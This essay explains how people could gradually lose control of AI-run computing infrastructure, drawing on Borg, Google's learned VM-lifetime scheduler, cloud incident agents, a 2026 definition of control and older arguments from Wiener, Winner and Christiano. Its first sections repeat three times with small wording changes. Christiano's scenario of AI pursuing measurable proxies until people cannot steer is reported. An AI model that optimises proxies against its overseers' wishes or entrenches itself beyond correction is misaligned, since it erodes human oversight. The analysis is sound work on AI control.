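# How people could gradually lose control of computing infrastructure run by AI

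## What is being controlled, and what would it mean to lose control of it?

An infrastructure-scale computing system is a network of sensors, processors and automated controllers that spans many sites and owners and supports essential services. Cloud platforms, communications, electronic markets and parts of the power supply run on such networks, and AI systems make a growing share of the operating decisions. Gradual loss of control would mean that people slowly lose the ability to direct a network while it keeps working, mostly because they hand over one task after another to AI for sensible reasons. To judge how likely this is, we need to know something about how these networks work and define control strictly enough to tell when someone has lost it.

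### From sensors to services

The bottom layer of computing infrastructure takes measurements. Some come from physical instruments, such as the temperature probes and power meters in a data centre, but many come from software that reports on itself. Networks carry those readings along with customers' traffic. Processors do the work, and a program called a scheduler picks the machine that will run each job. The top layer is the services people notice, such as email, card payments, hospital records and the forecasts a grid operator uses. The lower layers also depend on services like these, because a data centre needs electricity and cooling, and the firms that supply them use computers too.

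Google's scheduler, Borg, is a useful example because its engineers described it in detail. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains that Borg divides machines into cells, and that the median cell has about 10,000 machines. Each machine runs a small program that starts and stops jobs, restarts them when they fail, and reports on the machine's condition. A central controller polls every machine every few seconds, and it runs in five copies so that one failure does not stop it. This automation let each engineer look after a few tens of thousands of machines. By 2015, well before language models were used in operations, Borg was already assigning ordinary jobs to machines under rules that people had written, without a person choosing where each job ran.

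The theorist Benjamin Bratton, in a 2014 essay and then in his book *The Stack* (2016), described minerals and energy, clouds, cities, addresses, interfaces and users as layers of one planetary-scale computing structure that nobody had planned. An older term, technosphere, dates from 1960 and covers everything non-living that people have made, including roads and buildings as well as computers. Both ideas help convey scale but are less useful for asking about control, because the planet-wide network has no single owner or control room. A cloud company can reconfigure its own buildings but not the utility's substations or another carrier's cables. It therefore helps to start with one loop inside one company.

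### One trip round the loop

A control loop repeatedly senses a state, decides what to do and acts on it. Kubernetes is a system that manages jobs across many machines, and its documentation page *Controllers* explains control loops using a thermostat. A person sets the desired temperature, and the thermostat reads the current one and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Kubernetes runs many such loops, each of which manages one aspect of the system and posts its results where other loops can read them and react. *Controllers* says that the system as a whole may never reach a stable state, and that this is normal.

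*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate loop in Google's cloud. Customers rent virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer, and several of them share one physical host. Google tries to keep some hosts empty so that it can fit in very large virtual machines, install security updates or save power. When the latest readings show too few empty hosts in a pool, a program picks a host with few virtual machines, closes it to new ones and looks for other hosts to take those that remain. It rules out hosts that lack room, then ranks the others by a list of scores in strict order of importance. Each virtual machine keeps running as it moves, apart from an interruption of seconds. The next readings show one host empty and another fuller, and the cycle repeats.

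One of the scores is a prediction. A host empties sooner if everything on it finishes at about the same time, but nobody tells Google how long a virtual machine will run. Ling and colleagues trained a model on roughly a million past examples to estimate it, and the scheduler repeats the estimate as time passes. In one case they plot, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days; if it is still going after a day, the model expects four more days, and after a week, ten more. For each candidate host the scheduler then computes

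ΔT = max(predicted exit of the newcomer − predicted exit of the host, 0)

where the host's exit is the latest predicted exit among the virtual machines already on it. If the newcomer would outlast the rest by 70 minutes, ΔT falls in the 60-to-90-minute bracket and the host gets a penalty of 2. Under 30 minutes the penalty is 0. Each prediction takes about nine millionths of a second, which makes it cheap to repeat. In pilots on live pools, the share of empty hosts rose by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points. That is a real saving, and it gives a fair idea of why companies put learned models in such places.

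### Rules, learned controllers and agents

That loop combines two kinds of decision-making. The order of the scores is a fixed rule written by an engineer, and another engineer can read it and predict what it will do. The lifetime model is part of a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from an AI model's reasoning rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers can measure how often such a model is right, but it is harder to work out why it gave a particular answer.

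Ling and colleagues limited their model's influence on scheduling. In the version that Google deployed across its fleet for one family of virtual machines, the model's lifetime prediction matters only when all the more important scores are equal. They also designed a version that gives predicted lifetimes more weight, and they note that it makes choices the old scheduler could not have made. A single model serves the whole global fleet, because separate models for separate pools were harder to maintain and performed no better. Google tries each release on a small part of the fleet first, but an error that those trials missed would affect many data centres at once, which could not happen with local models that erred in different ways.

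An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan several steps and carry them out. Microsoft contrasts its Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents in cloud systems, with scripts that run the same action whatever the context. The agent investigates, draws on past incidents, and may restart a service in one case and add capacity in another, even when the symptom is the same. It can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. When Amazon released its comparable DevOps Agent for general use, InfoQ (2026) reported that the agent starts investigating when an alarm fires, without a person prompting it.

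The lifetime model can only supply a number where engineers designed the system to use one. An agent chooses what kind of action to take, so the practical limit on it is write authority, which is permission to change a live system rather than just read its data or give advice. According to Microsoft, permissions in its product determine what the agent can access, and a separate "run modes" setting determines whether it has to ask before acting.

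### A definition of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the writing on loss of control never explains what control is, and offers a definition. Someone is in control if they can set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a lottery win, because it depends on luck. The "someone" may be a person, a company or a looser group.

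The definition depends on what people can get done, not directly on whether an AI obeys. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, which matters a good deal in slow, undramatic cases.

Chin and colleagues name four conditions for control. People must be able to set goals and change them later, and they need a working control loop. They also need what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means responses that are varied, strong and fast enough to deal with whatever happens in the surroundings. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Any of these conditions can fail in a cloud company without its customers noticing.

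The first thing people could lose control of is the system's goals. A company might spend years training its scheduler to pack jobs tightly, and its managers might then want to move work to the hours when clean power is plentiful. If retraining and retesting would cost more than they are willing to spend, they would drop the idea. Every job would still run, but the scheduler would keep a goal that the managers had wanted to change. Chin and colleagues describe this as goals calcifying, because an organisation that has bought an expensive AI system becomes reluctant to change its own goals when changing the system would also be expensive.

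Borg provides an example of a broken loop. It is designed to keep existing jobs running even if every copy of the central controller fails (Verma et al.). This is good engineering, and a person reading email would see nothing wrong. But until the controller comes back, the company cannot start new jobs or update existing ones, and jobs from machines that die are not moved elsewhere.

Several cells in Borg, Google's cluster manager, took in more than 10,000 tasks a minute. An engineer placing one task by hand every second would get through 60 a minute, or about one in 167. Permission to place tasks by hand would therefore help little if the scheduler went wrong on a busy day, and engineers would have no reason to discover this limit when the system was quiet.

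A system pursuing a misaligned sub-goal can appear to be succeeding. Tight packing comes near the end of Borg's list of scores, so that it cannot override other aims such as spreading a service's copies across equipment that is unlikely to fail together. If a cost-cutting team moved packing to the top, the scheduler would hit its target, but it might do so by putting all the copies of a bank's service in one row of racks. The bank would see no problem until that row lost power and every copy failed at once.

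The four conditions overlap, as Chin and colleagues admit. The scheduler that is too expensive to retrain could equally count as a part whose goal no longer matches the company's. Chin and colleagues also write the definition as a function f(g, s), which equals yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system good enough to achieve it reliably. Someone is in control of g if they have some s available for which f(g, s) = yes. I would not rely on this as mathematics, since the meanings of "plausible" and "reliably" depend on the context.

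## What is being controlled, and what would it mean to lose control of it?

An infrastructure-scale computing system is a network of sensors, processors and automated controllers that spans many sites and owners, and that essential services depend on. Cloud platforms, communications, electronic markets and parts of the power supply run on such networks, and AI systems make a growing share of the operating decisions in them. Gradual loss of control would mean that people slowly lose the ability to steer such a network while it keeps working, mostly because they hand over one task after another for sensible reasons. To judge how likely this is, we need to know something about how these networks work and define control strictly enough to tell when somebody has lost it.

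### From sensors to services

The bottom layer of computing infrastructure takes measurements. Some come from physical instruments, such as the temperature probes and power meters in a data centre, but many come from software that reports on itself. Networks carry these measurements along with customers' traffic. Processors do the work, and a program called a scheduler picks the machine for each job. The top layer is the services people notice, such as email, card payments, hospital records and the forecasts a grid operator uses. The lower layers also depend on the services above them, because a data centre needs electricity and cooling, and the firms that supply them use computers too.

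Google's scheduler, Borg, is a good example because its engineers described it in detail. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains that Borg divides machines into cells, with about 10,000 machines in the median cell. Each machine runs a small program that starts and stops jobs, restarts them when they fail, and reports on the machine's condition. A central controller polls every machine every few seconds, and it runs in five copies so that one failure does not stop it. With these tools, Google's engineers each looked after a few tens of thousands of machines. So by 2015, well before anyone put a language model into operations, people wrote the rules for placing ordinary jobs, and Borg applied those rules to choose where each job ran.

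The theorist Benjamin Bratton's 2014 essay and his book *The Stack* (2016) treat the earth's raw materials, clouds, cities, addresses, interfaces and users as layers of one planetary-scale computing structure that came about by accident. An older word, technosphere, dates from 1960 and covers everything non-living that people have made, including roads and buildings as well as computers. Both ideas help convey scale but are less useful for asking about control, because the planet-wide network has no single owner or control room. A cloud company can reconfigure its own buildings but not the utility's substations or another carrier's cables. It helps to start smaller, with one loop inside one company.

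### One trip round the loop

A control loop repeatedly senses a state, decides what to do and acts. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a documentation page for a system that manages jobs across many machines, gives the example of a thermostat. A person sets the desired temperature, and the device reads the current one and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Kubernetes runs many such loops, each for one aspect of the system, and each posts its results where other loops can read them and react. The page says that the system as a whole may never reach a stable state, and treats this as normal.

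*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate loop in Google's cloud. Customers rent virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer, and several of them share one physical host. Google tries to keep some hosts empty so that it can fit in very large virtual machines, install security updates or save power. When the latest readings show too few empty hosts in a pool, a program picks a host with little on it, stops placing new virtual machines there and looks for somewhere to put the remaining ones. It rules out hosts that lack room, then ranks the others by a list of scores in strict order of importance. The virtual machine moves while still running, with an interruption of seconds. The next readings show one host empty and another fuller, and the cycle repeats.

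One of the scores is a prediction. A host empties sooner if everything on it finishes at about the same time, but nobody tells Google how long a virtual machine will run. Ling and colleagues trained a model on roughly a million past examples to estimate it, and the scheduler repeats the estimate as time passes. In one case they plot, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days. If it is still going after a day, its expected remaining life is four days, and after a week it is ten. For each candidate host the scheduler then computes

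ΔT = max(predicted exit of the newcomer − predicted exit of the host, 0)

where the host's exit is the latest predicted exit among the virtual machines already on it. If the newcomer would outlast the rest by 70 minutes, ΔT falls in the 60-to-90-minute bracket and the host gets a penalty of 2. Under 30 minutes the penalty is 0. Each prediction takes about nine millionths of a second, which makes it cheap to repeat. In pilots on live pools, the share of empty hosts rose by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points. That is a real saving, and it gives a fair idea of why companies put learned models in such places.

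### Rules, learned controllers and agents

That loop mixes two kinds of decision-making. The order of the scores is a fixed rule that one engineer wrote and another can read to predict what it will do. The lifetime model is part of a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from an AI model's reasoning, not from rules written by engineers. Engineers can measure how often such a model is right, but working out why it gave a particular answer is harder.

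In the version that Google deployed across its fleet for one family of virtual machines, Ling and colleagues let their model's lifetime prediction affect the scheduler's choice only when all the more important scores are tied. They also designed a version that gives predicted lifetimes more weight, and they note that it makes choices the old scheduler could not have made. A single model serves the whole global fleet because separate models for separate pools were harder to maintain and performed no better. Google tries each release on a small part of the fleet first, but an error that those trials missed could appear in many data centres at once. This would be less likely with many local models that err in different ways.

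An AI agent, in this setting, is a program built on an AI model that plans several steps and carries them out. Microsoft contrasts its Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents in cloud systems, with ordinary scripts that run the same action whatever the context. The agent investigates, draws on past incidents, and may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. It can use any command in Azure's command-line tool. Amazon has a comparable product, the DevOps Agent. InfoQ (2026) reported at its general release that it starts investigating when an alarm fires, without a person prompting it.

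The lifetime model can only supply a number where engineers have provided for one. An agent chooses what kind of action to take, so the practical limit on it is write authority, meaning permission to change a live system rather than just read its data or give advice. For Azure's agent, Microsoft explains that permissions determine what the agent can reach, while a separate setting, "run modes", determines whether it has to ask first.

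### A definition of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the writing on loss of control never explains what control is. It defines a person, company or looser group as being in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, or a lottery win, which depends on luck.

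The definition is about what people can get done, whether or not any AI obeys them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, which matters a good deal in slow, undramatic cases.

Chin and colleagues name four conditions for control. People must be able to set goals and reset them later, and they need a working control loop. They also need what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means responses that are varied, strong and fast enough to handle whatever happens in the system's surroundings. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough. Any of these conditions can fail at a cloud company without its customers noticing.

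People could lose control of the goals that an AI system serves. For example, a company might spend years training its scheduler to pack jobs tightly, and its managers might then want to move work to the hours when clean power is plentiful. If retraining and retesting would cost more than they are willing to spend, they would drop the idea. Every job would still run, but not on the schedule the managers wanted. Chin and colleagues describe this as goals calcifying, in which an organisation buys an expensive AI system and then becomes reluctant to change its mind because of the cost of changing the system.

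Borg itself provides an example of a broken loop. Verma and colleagues designed it so that running jobs carry on even if every copy of the central controller fails. This is good engineering, and a person reading email would see nothing wrong. But until the controller comes back, nobody can start a new job or update an existing one, and jobs from machines that fail do not restart elsewhere.

Several cells in Borg, Google's cluster manager, took in more than 10,000 tasks a minute. An engineer who placed one task by hand every second would place 60 a minute, or about one in 167. Permission to place tasks by hand would therefore do little to help if the scheduler went wrong on a busy day, and engineers have no reason to discover this when the load is light.

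A scheduler can appear to succeed while pursuing a misaligned sub-goal. Borg puts packing jobs tightly onto machines near the end of its list of scores, so that it cannot override other aims such as spreading a service's copies across equipment that is unlikely to fail together. If a cost-cutting team moved packing to the top, the scheduler would hit its target, but it might do so by crowding every copy of a bank's service into one row of racks. The bank would notice nothing wrong until that row lost power and all the copies failed at once.

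The conditions overlap, as Chin and colleagues admit. The scheduler that is too expensive to retrain could equally count as a part whose goal no longer matches the company's. They also write the definition as a function, where f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system good enough to achieve it reliably. Someone controls g if they have an s available for which f(g, s) = yes. This is less exact than it looks, because what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on the context. Still, the definition implies that if the automated scheduler is the only s a company has available, the company controls its goal only as long as that scheduler does what the company wants.

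### Whose control, and at what level?

This definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have been around for a long time. Asking whether people have lost control is therefore not very useful unless we specify who is supposed to have control and what they are trying to achieve with it.

The running example is a delivery company. The company sets routes and deadlines, and the driver steers. If a truck skids off the road, the driver has lost control, but the company can send another truck. If an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company has lost control too. If a driver steals the load, the company has lost control even though the driver is still fully in control of the truck.

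People can lose control of a cloud at one level while keeping it at another. An engineer on call may no longer know where the scheduler sends jobs or why, even though the company still meets every promise to its customers and could replace the scheduler. Similarly, the company may control its platform while a hospital that rents capacity on it has no realistic way to leave. Losses at lower levels are often harmless, and a manager who insisted on preventing all of them would get little done. The concern is losses that become permanent and spread to higher levels.

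Some theorists reject the language of control. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argued in 2025 that outsiders can only perturb a social system, not command it, and that people should aim for "attunement" instead. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement, which involves observing a system and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply seems right for a company and its scheduler, but it is weaker for the planet-wide network, because it is hard to name anyone who could set a goal for the whole network.

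### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawmakers usually describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the system cannot decide without their input. A person is on the loop if the system decides by default but the person can stop, change or override it. A person is out of the loop if the system decides and the person has no effective way to correct it.

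The first two definitions follow *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares them to a gate and a switch. An approval button is a gate, and a thirty-second window in which to veto is a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but if the operator has fallen asleep, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that goes ahead unless vetoed does.

Being on the loop covers jobs as different as watching a system live, reading its logs a week later, and setting its limits beforehand. In Baum and Laux's example, a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person who can adjust the trigger distance in advance still has a corrective role. Google's engineers have roughly the same role with their scheduler, since they are on the loop for its policy but out of the loop for any single placement.

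None of these positions guarantees that the person can do anything useful. *Humanwashing*, a critique of this vocabulary, is blunt about it.

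## What is being controlled, and what would it mean to lose control of it?

An infrastructure-scale computing system is a network of sensors, processors and automated controllers that spans many sites and owners and that essential services depend on. Cloud platforms, communications, electronic markets and parts of the power supply run on such networks, and AI systems make a growing share of the operating decisions. Gradual loss of control would mean that people slowly lose the ability to steer such a network while it keeps working, mostly because they hand over one task after another for sensible reasons. Judging how likely this is requires some knowledge of how these networks work and a definition of control strict enough to tell when people have lost it.

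### From sensors to services

The bottom layer of computing infrastructure takes measurements. Some come from physical sensors, such as the temperature probes and power meters in a data centre, but many come from software that reports on itself. Networks carry these readings along with customers' traffic. Processors run the jobs, and a program called the scheduler picks the machine for each one. The top layer is the services people notice, such as email, card payments, hospital records and the forecasts a grid operator uses. The lower layers also depend on the upper ones, because a data centre needs electricity and cooling, and the firms that supply them use computers too.

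Google's scheduler, Borg, is a good example because its engineers described it in detail in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015). Borg divides machines into cells, and the median cell has about 10,000 machines. Each machine runs a small program that starts and stops jobs, restarts them when they fail, and reports on the machine's condition. A central controller, which runs in five copies so that one failure does not stop it, polls every machine every few seconds. With these tools, Google's engineers each looked after a few tens of thousands of machines. By 2015, well before anyone put a language model into operations, people wrote the rules for placing ordinary jobs but no longer chose where each one ran.

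Some writers have tried to describe the world's computing infrastructure as a whole. The theorist Benjamin Bratton, in a 2014 essay and then in his book *The Stack* (2016), treated the earth's raw materials, clouds, cities, addresses, interfaces and users as layers of one planetary-scale computing structure that came about by accident. An older term, technosphere, dates from 1960 and covers everything non-living that people have made, including roads and buildings as well as computers. These concepts help convey scale but are less useful for asking about control, because the planet-wide network has no single owner and no control room. A cloud company can reconfigure its own buildings but not the utility's substations or another carrier's cables. It therefore helps to start with one loop inside one company.

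### One trip round the loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing a state, deciding what to do and acting on it. Kubernetes, a system that manages jobs across many machines, runs many such loops. Its documentation page *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat. A person sets the desired temperature, and the device reads the current one and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Each loop in Kubernetes manages one aspect of the system and posts its results where other loops can read them and react. The system as a whole may never settle into a stable state, and its designers treat this as normal.

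*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate loop in Google's cloud. Customers rent virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and several can share one physical host. Google tries to keep some hosts empty so that it can fit in very large virtual machines, install security updates or save power. When the latest readings show too few empty hosts in a pool, a program picks a host with few virtual machines on it, closes it to new ones and looks for other hosts to take those that remain. It rules out hosts that lack room, then ranks the rest by a list of scores in strict order of importance. Each virtual machine moves while still running, with an interruption of seconds. The next readings show one host empty and another fuller, and the cycle repeats.

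One of the scores is a prediction. A host empties sooner if everything on it finishes at about the same time, but nobody tells Google how long a virtual machine will run. Ling and colleagues trained a model on roughly a million past examples to estimate it, and the scheduler repeats the estimate as time passes. In one case they plot, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days. If it is still going after a day, its expected remaining life is four days, and after a week it is ten. For each candidate host the scheduler then computes

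ΔT = max(predicted exit of the newcomer − predicted exit of the host, 0)

where the host's exit is the latest predicted exit among the virtual machines already on it. If the newcomer would outlast the rest by 70 minutes, ΔT falls in the 60-to-90-minute bracket and the host gets a penalty of 2. Under 30 minutes the penalty is 0. Each prediction takes about nine millionths of a second, which makes it cheap to repeat. In pilots on live pools, the share of empty hosts rose by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points. That is a real saving, and it gives a fair idea of why companies put learned models in such places.

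### Rules, learned controllers and agents

That loop makes decisions in two ways. The order of the scores is a fixed rule that an engineer wrote, and another engineer can read it and predict what it will do. The lifetime model is part of a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from an AI model's reasoning, not from rules written by engineers. Engineers can measure how often such a model is right, but it is harder to work out why it gave a particular answer.

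Ling and colleagues limited their model's influence on scheduling. In the version that Google deployed across its fleet for one family of virtual machines, the scheduler uses the model's lifetime predictions only when all the more important scores are equal. They also designed a version that gives predicted lifetimes more weight, and they note that it makes choices the old scheduler could not have made. A single model serves the whole global fleet, because separate models for separate pools were harder to maintain and performed no better. Google tests each release on a small part of the fleet first, but an error that those tests missed could appear in many data centres at once. That would be less likely with many local models that err in different ways.

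An AI agent, in this setting, is a program built on an AI model that plans several steps and carries them out. Microsoft contrasts its Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents in cloud systems, with ordinary scripts that run the same action whatever the context. The agent investigates, draws on past incidents, and may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. It can use any command in Azure's command-line tool. When Amazon's comparable product, the DevOps Agent, became generally available, InfoQ (2026) reported that it starts investigating when an alarm fires, without a person prompting it.

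Unlike the lifetime model, which can only supply a number where engineers have provided for one, an agent chooses what kind of action to take. The practical limit on it is therefore write authority, which is permission to change a live system rather than just read its data or give advice. Azure's agent has two separate settings. According to Microsoft, permissions determine what the agent can reach, and "run modes" determine whether it has to ask before acting.

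### A definition of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the writing on loss of control never explains what control is, and offers a definition. Someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and can reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, or a lottery win, which depends on luck. The "someone" may be a person, a company or a looser group.

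The definition is about what people can get done and doesn't specify whether any AI obeys them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, which matters a good deal in slow, undramatic cases.

Chin and colleagues name four conditions for control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working control loop. They also need what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses, strong and fast enough, to deal with whatever happens in the environment. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole well enough. Any of these conditions can fail in a cloud company without its customers noticing.

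People could lose control of the goals an AI system pursues. A company might spend years training its scheduler to pack jobs tightly, then want to move work to the hours when clean power is plentiful. If retraining and retesting would cost more than its managers are willing to spend, they would drop the idea, even though every job would still run. Chin and colleagues describe this as goals calcifying: an organisation buys an AI system at great expense, then becomes reluctant to change its mind because of the cost of changing the system.

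Borg is an example of a broken loop. Verma and colleagues designed it so that running jobs carry on even if every copy of the central controller fails. This is good engineering, and a person reading email would notice nothing wrong. But until the controller comes back, nobody can start a new job or update an existing one, and jobs on machines that fail do not restart elsewhere.

Several Borg cells took in more than 10,000 tasks a minute. An engineer who placed one task by hand every second would place 60 a minute, or about one in 167. Permission to place tasks by hand is therefore not much of a remedy if the scheduler goes wrong on a busy day, and nobody has any reason to discover this limit while the load is light.

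A system can appear to work well while pursuing a misaligned sub-goal. Tight packing comes near the end of Borg's list of scores, so it cannot override aims such as spreading a service's copies across equipment that is unlikely to fail together. If a cost-cutting team moved packing to the top, the scheduler would hit its target, but it might do so by putting all the copies of a bank's service in one row of racks. The bank would then see no problem until that row lost power and every copy failed at once.

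The conditions overlap, as Chin and colleagues admit. The scheduler that is too expensive to retrain could equally count as a part whose goal no longer matches the company's. They also write the definition as a function, where f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system good enough to achieve it reliably. Someone controls g if they have some s available for which the answer is yes. The notation is less exact than it looks, because what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on the context. Still, it shows that control depends on which systems are available. If the automated scheduler is the only s a company has left, the company controls its goal only for as long as that scheduler does what the company wants.

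### Whose control, and at what level?

This definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have been around for a long time. Asking whether people have lost control is therefore not very useful without specifying who is meant to have control and what goal they are trying to achieve.

The running example is a delivery company. The company sets routes and deadlines, and the driver steers. If a truck skids off the road, the driver has lost control, but the company can send another truck. If an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company has lost control too. If a driver steals the load, the company has lost control even though the driver still has full control of the truck.

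People can lose control of a cloud at one level and keep it at another. An engineer on call may no longer know where the scheduler sends jobs or why, while the company still meets every promise to its customers and could replace the scheduler. One level up, the company may have firm control of its platform while a hospital that rents space there has no realistic way to leave. Losses of control at lower levels are often harmless, and a manager who insisted on preventing all of them would get little done. The losses to worry about are those that become permanent and spread to higher levels.

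Watson and Brezovec rejected the vocabulary of control in 2025, arguing that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it, and that people should aim for "attunement" instead. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement, which involves observing a system and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply seems right for a company and its scheduler, but it is weaker for the planet-wide network, because it is hard to name anyone who could set a goal for the whole network.

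### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the system cannot decide without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the system decides by default but they can stop, change or override the decision. A person is out of the loop if the system decides and they have no effective way to correct it.

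The wording for "in" and "on" the loop follows *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares them to a gate and a switch. An approval button is a gate, and a thirty-second veto window is a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but if the operator has fallen asleep, an action that needs approval will not happen, while one that needs a veto to stop it will go ahead.

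Being on the loop can mean quite different jobs, such as watching the system live, reading its logs a week later, or setting limits beforehand. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person who can adjust the trigger distance in advance still has a corrective role. Google's engineers have roughly the same role with their scheduler, because they can adjust its policy but are out of the loop for individual placements.

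None of these positions guarantees that the person can do anything useful. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of this vocabulary, argues that describing a human as "in" or "on" the loop does little to explain what the person does. It draws on an older distinction between a control loop and an information loop. An engineer who has excellent dashboards but no write authority is only in the information loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase separately to aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's answers become training data. One click on "approve" can now serve all three purposes, which may be part of the confusion.

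In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners regarded human in the loop as the current default, and they widely expected a shift to human on the loop. One practitioner, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The interviews record expectations rather than what firms did, but Microsoft already has a procedure based on the same idea. Operators run the agent in review mode for two to four weeks, find the patterns that reviewers consistently approve, and switch those to autonomous. The approvals show that the reviewers were satisfied, but not how closely they were still checking by the fourth week.

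## How could people lose control when nothing breaks?

Letting Microsoft's agent carry out familiar actions without asking is a sensible way to save time. The argument for gradual loss of control is that people will make thousands of choices like this one, each for a good reason, and end up with a network they cannot steer. No machine has to fail and no AI has to seek power. Writers have made versions of this argument since at least 1960, and most versions rely on some or all of five premises:

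1. Each delegation to an automated system saves somebody time or money.
2. Automated decisions multiply faster than the people who review them.
3. People's goals harden into targets that a machine can measure.
4. Automated systems come to depend on one another.
5. Withdrawing from these systems becomes too costly.

If all five are true, people could hold every password and every legal right over a network and still have no practical way to make it serve a different goal.

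### Where the argument comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that, contrary to common belief, people can't always interfere with a machine they have built. Even if they could understand everything the machine does, understanding it might take them longer than the machine takes to act, and their criticism would then come too late to matter.

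Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to press it. People can therefore lose control because they lack information as well as because they lack power. The premises about reviewers and measured targets are mainly about information.

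Wiener's main example was a program that had learned to beat its programmer at checkers. That programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* a few months later that "a machine is not a genie". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his argument that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he later called another Wiener paper level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 one. Samuel's reply counters the idea that machines have a will of their own, but Wiener's point about speed doesn't depend on that idea, because a machine that follows its instructions exactly can still act faster than anyone can correct it.

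Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) moved the argument from single machines to whole societies. Winner took up the economist Robert Heilbroner's suggestion that technology seems to determine history mainly when innovation is fast and the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. He proposed calling this condition "technological drift". People remain the users and controllers of each device, but the devices interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Winner argued that nobody could have foreseen some of the effects, but that people could easily have foreseen and limited others, such as rising noise in cities. He described unintended consequences as "not not intended" because people had no plan to prevent them.

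In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to machine learning. He described AI making people much better at reaching goals they can measure, without a similar improvement for goals they can't. In his scenario, the measures eventually stop matching what people wanted, and people can no longer change society's direction. Christiano explained in the comments that he had focused on this period because people could still have acted during it. He thought that by the time there are armed robots, the important mistakes have already happened.

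Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in a few paragraphs of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about AI and national security. They argue that firms that refuse to rely on AI will fall behind those that do, and that once AI sets the pace, everyone will need more AI to keep up. Eventually, they expect "irreversible entanglement", in which people can't separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and have lost the skills to run these systems themselves.

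In 65 years the subject grew from one operator watching one machine to entire economies, but the evidence grew much less. These texts describe plausible mechanisms, and Winner uses a field study, but none of them measures how often the mechanisms operate or how far they go.

### Each delegation saves time or money

There is good evidence that delegation can save money. Google's predictions of how long virtual machines will run, for example, left more of its hosts empty and available. But people who can see what they save by delegating should also be able to see what they give up. A company that values its freedom to change course could treat that freedom like insurance and turn down any delegation that saves less than the lost freedom is worth. If every delegation passed this test, it is hard to see how they could add up to a disaster.

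The person who makes a choice may not be the one it harms, and some of the harm may appear only after many people have made the same choice. Winner illustrates this with the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who adopted snowmobiles in the 1960s. Snowmobiles let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer went wild, and then only organised groups of snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles were also expensive to buy and run. Many families had to sell their animals and give up herding, and a highly egalitarian community quickly divided into winners and losers.

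The herders got the faster roundup they wanted, but nobody chose the other changes that followed. A family that refused to buy a snowmobile would presumably have faced wild reindeer too, so refusing would not have preserved the old way of life. Similarly, if a cloud company's suppliers and customers all automate, it can keep its own staff in charge of every decision, but this will no longer be practical because the companies it deals with will move faster.

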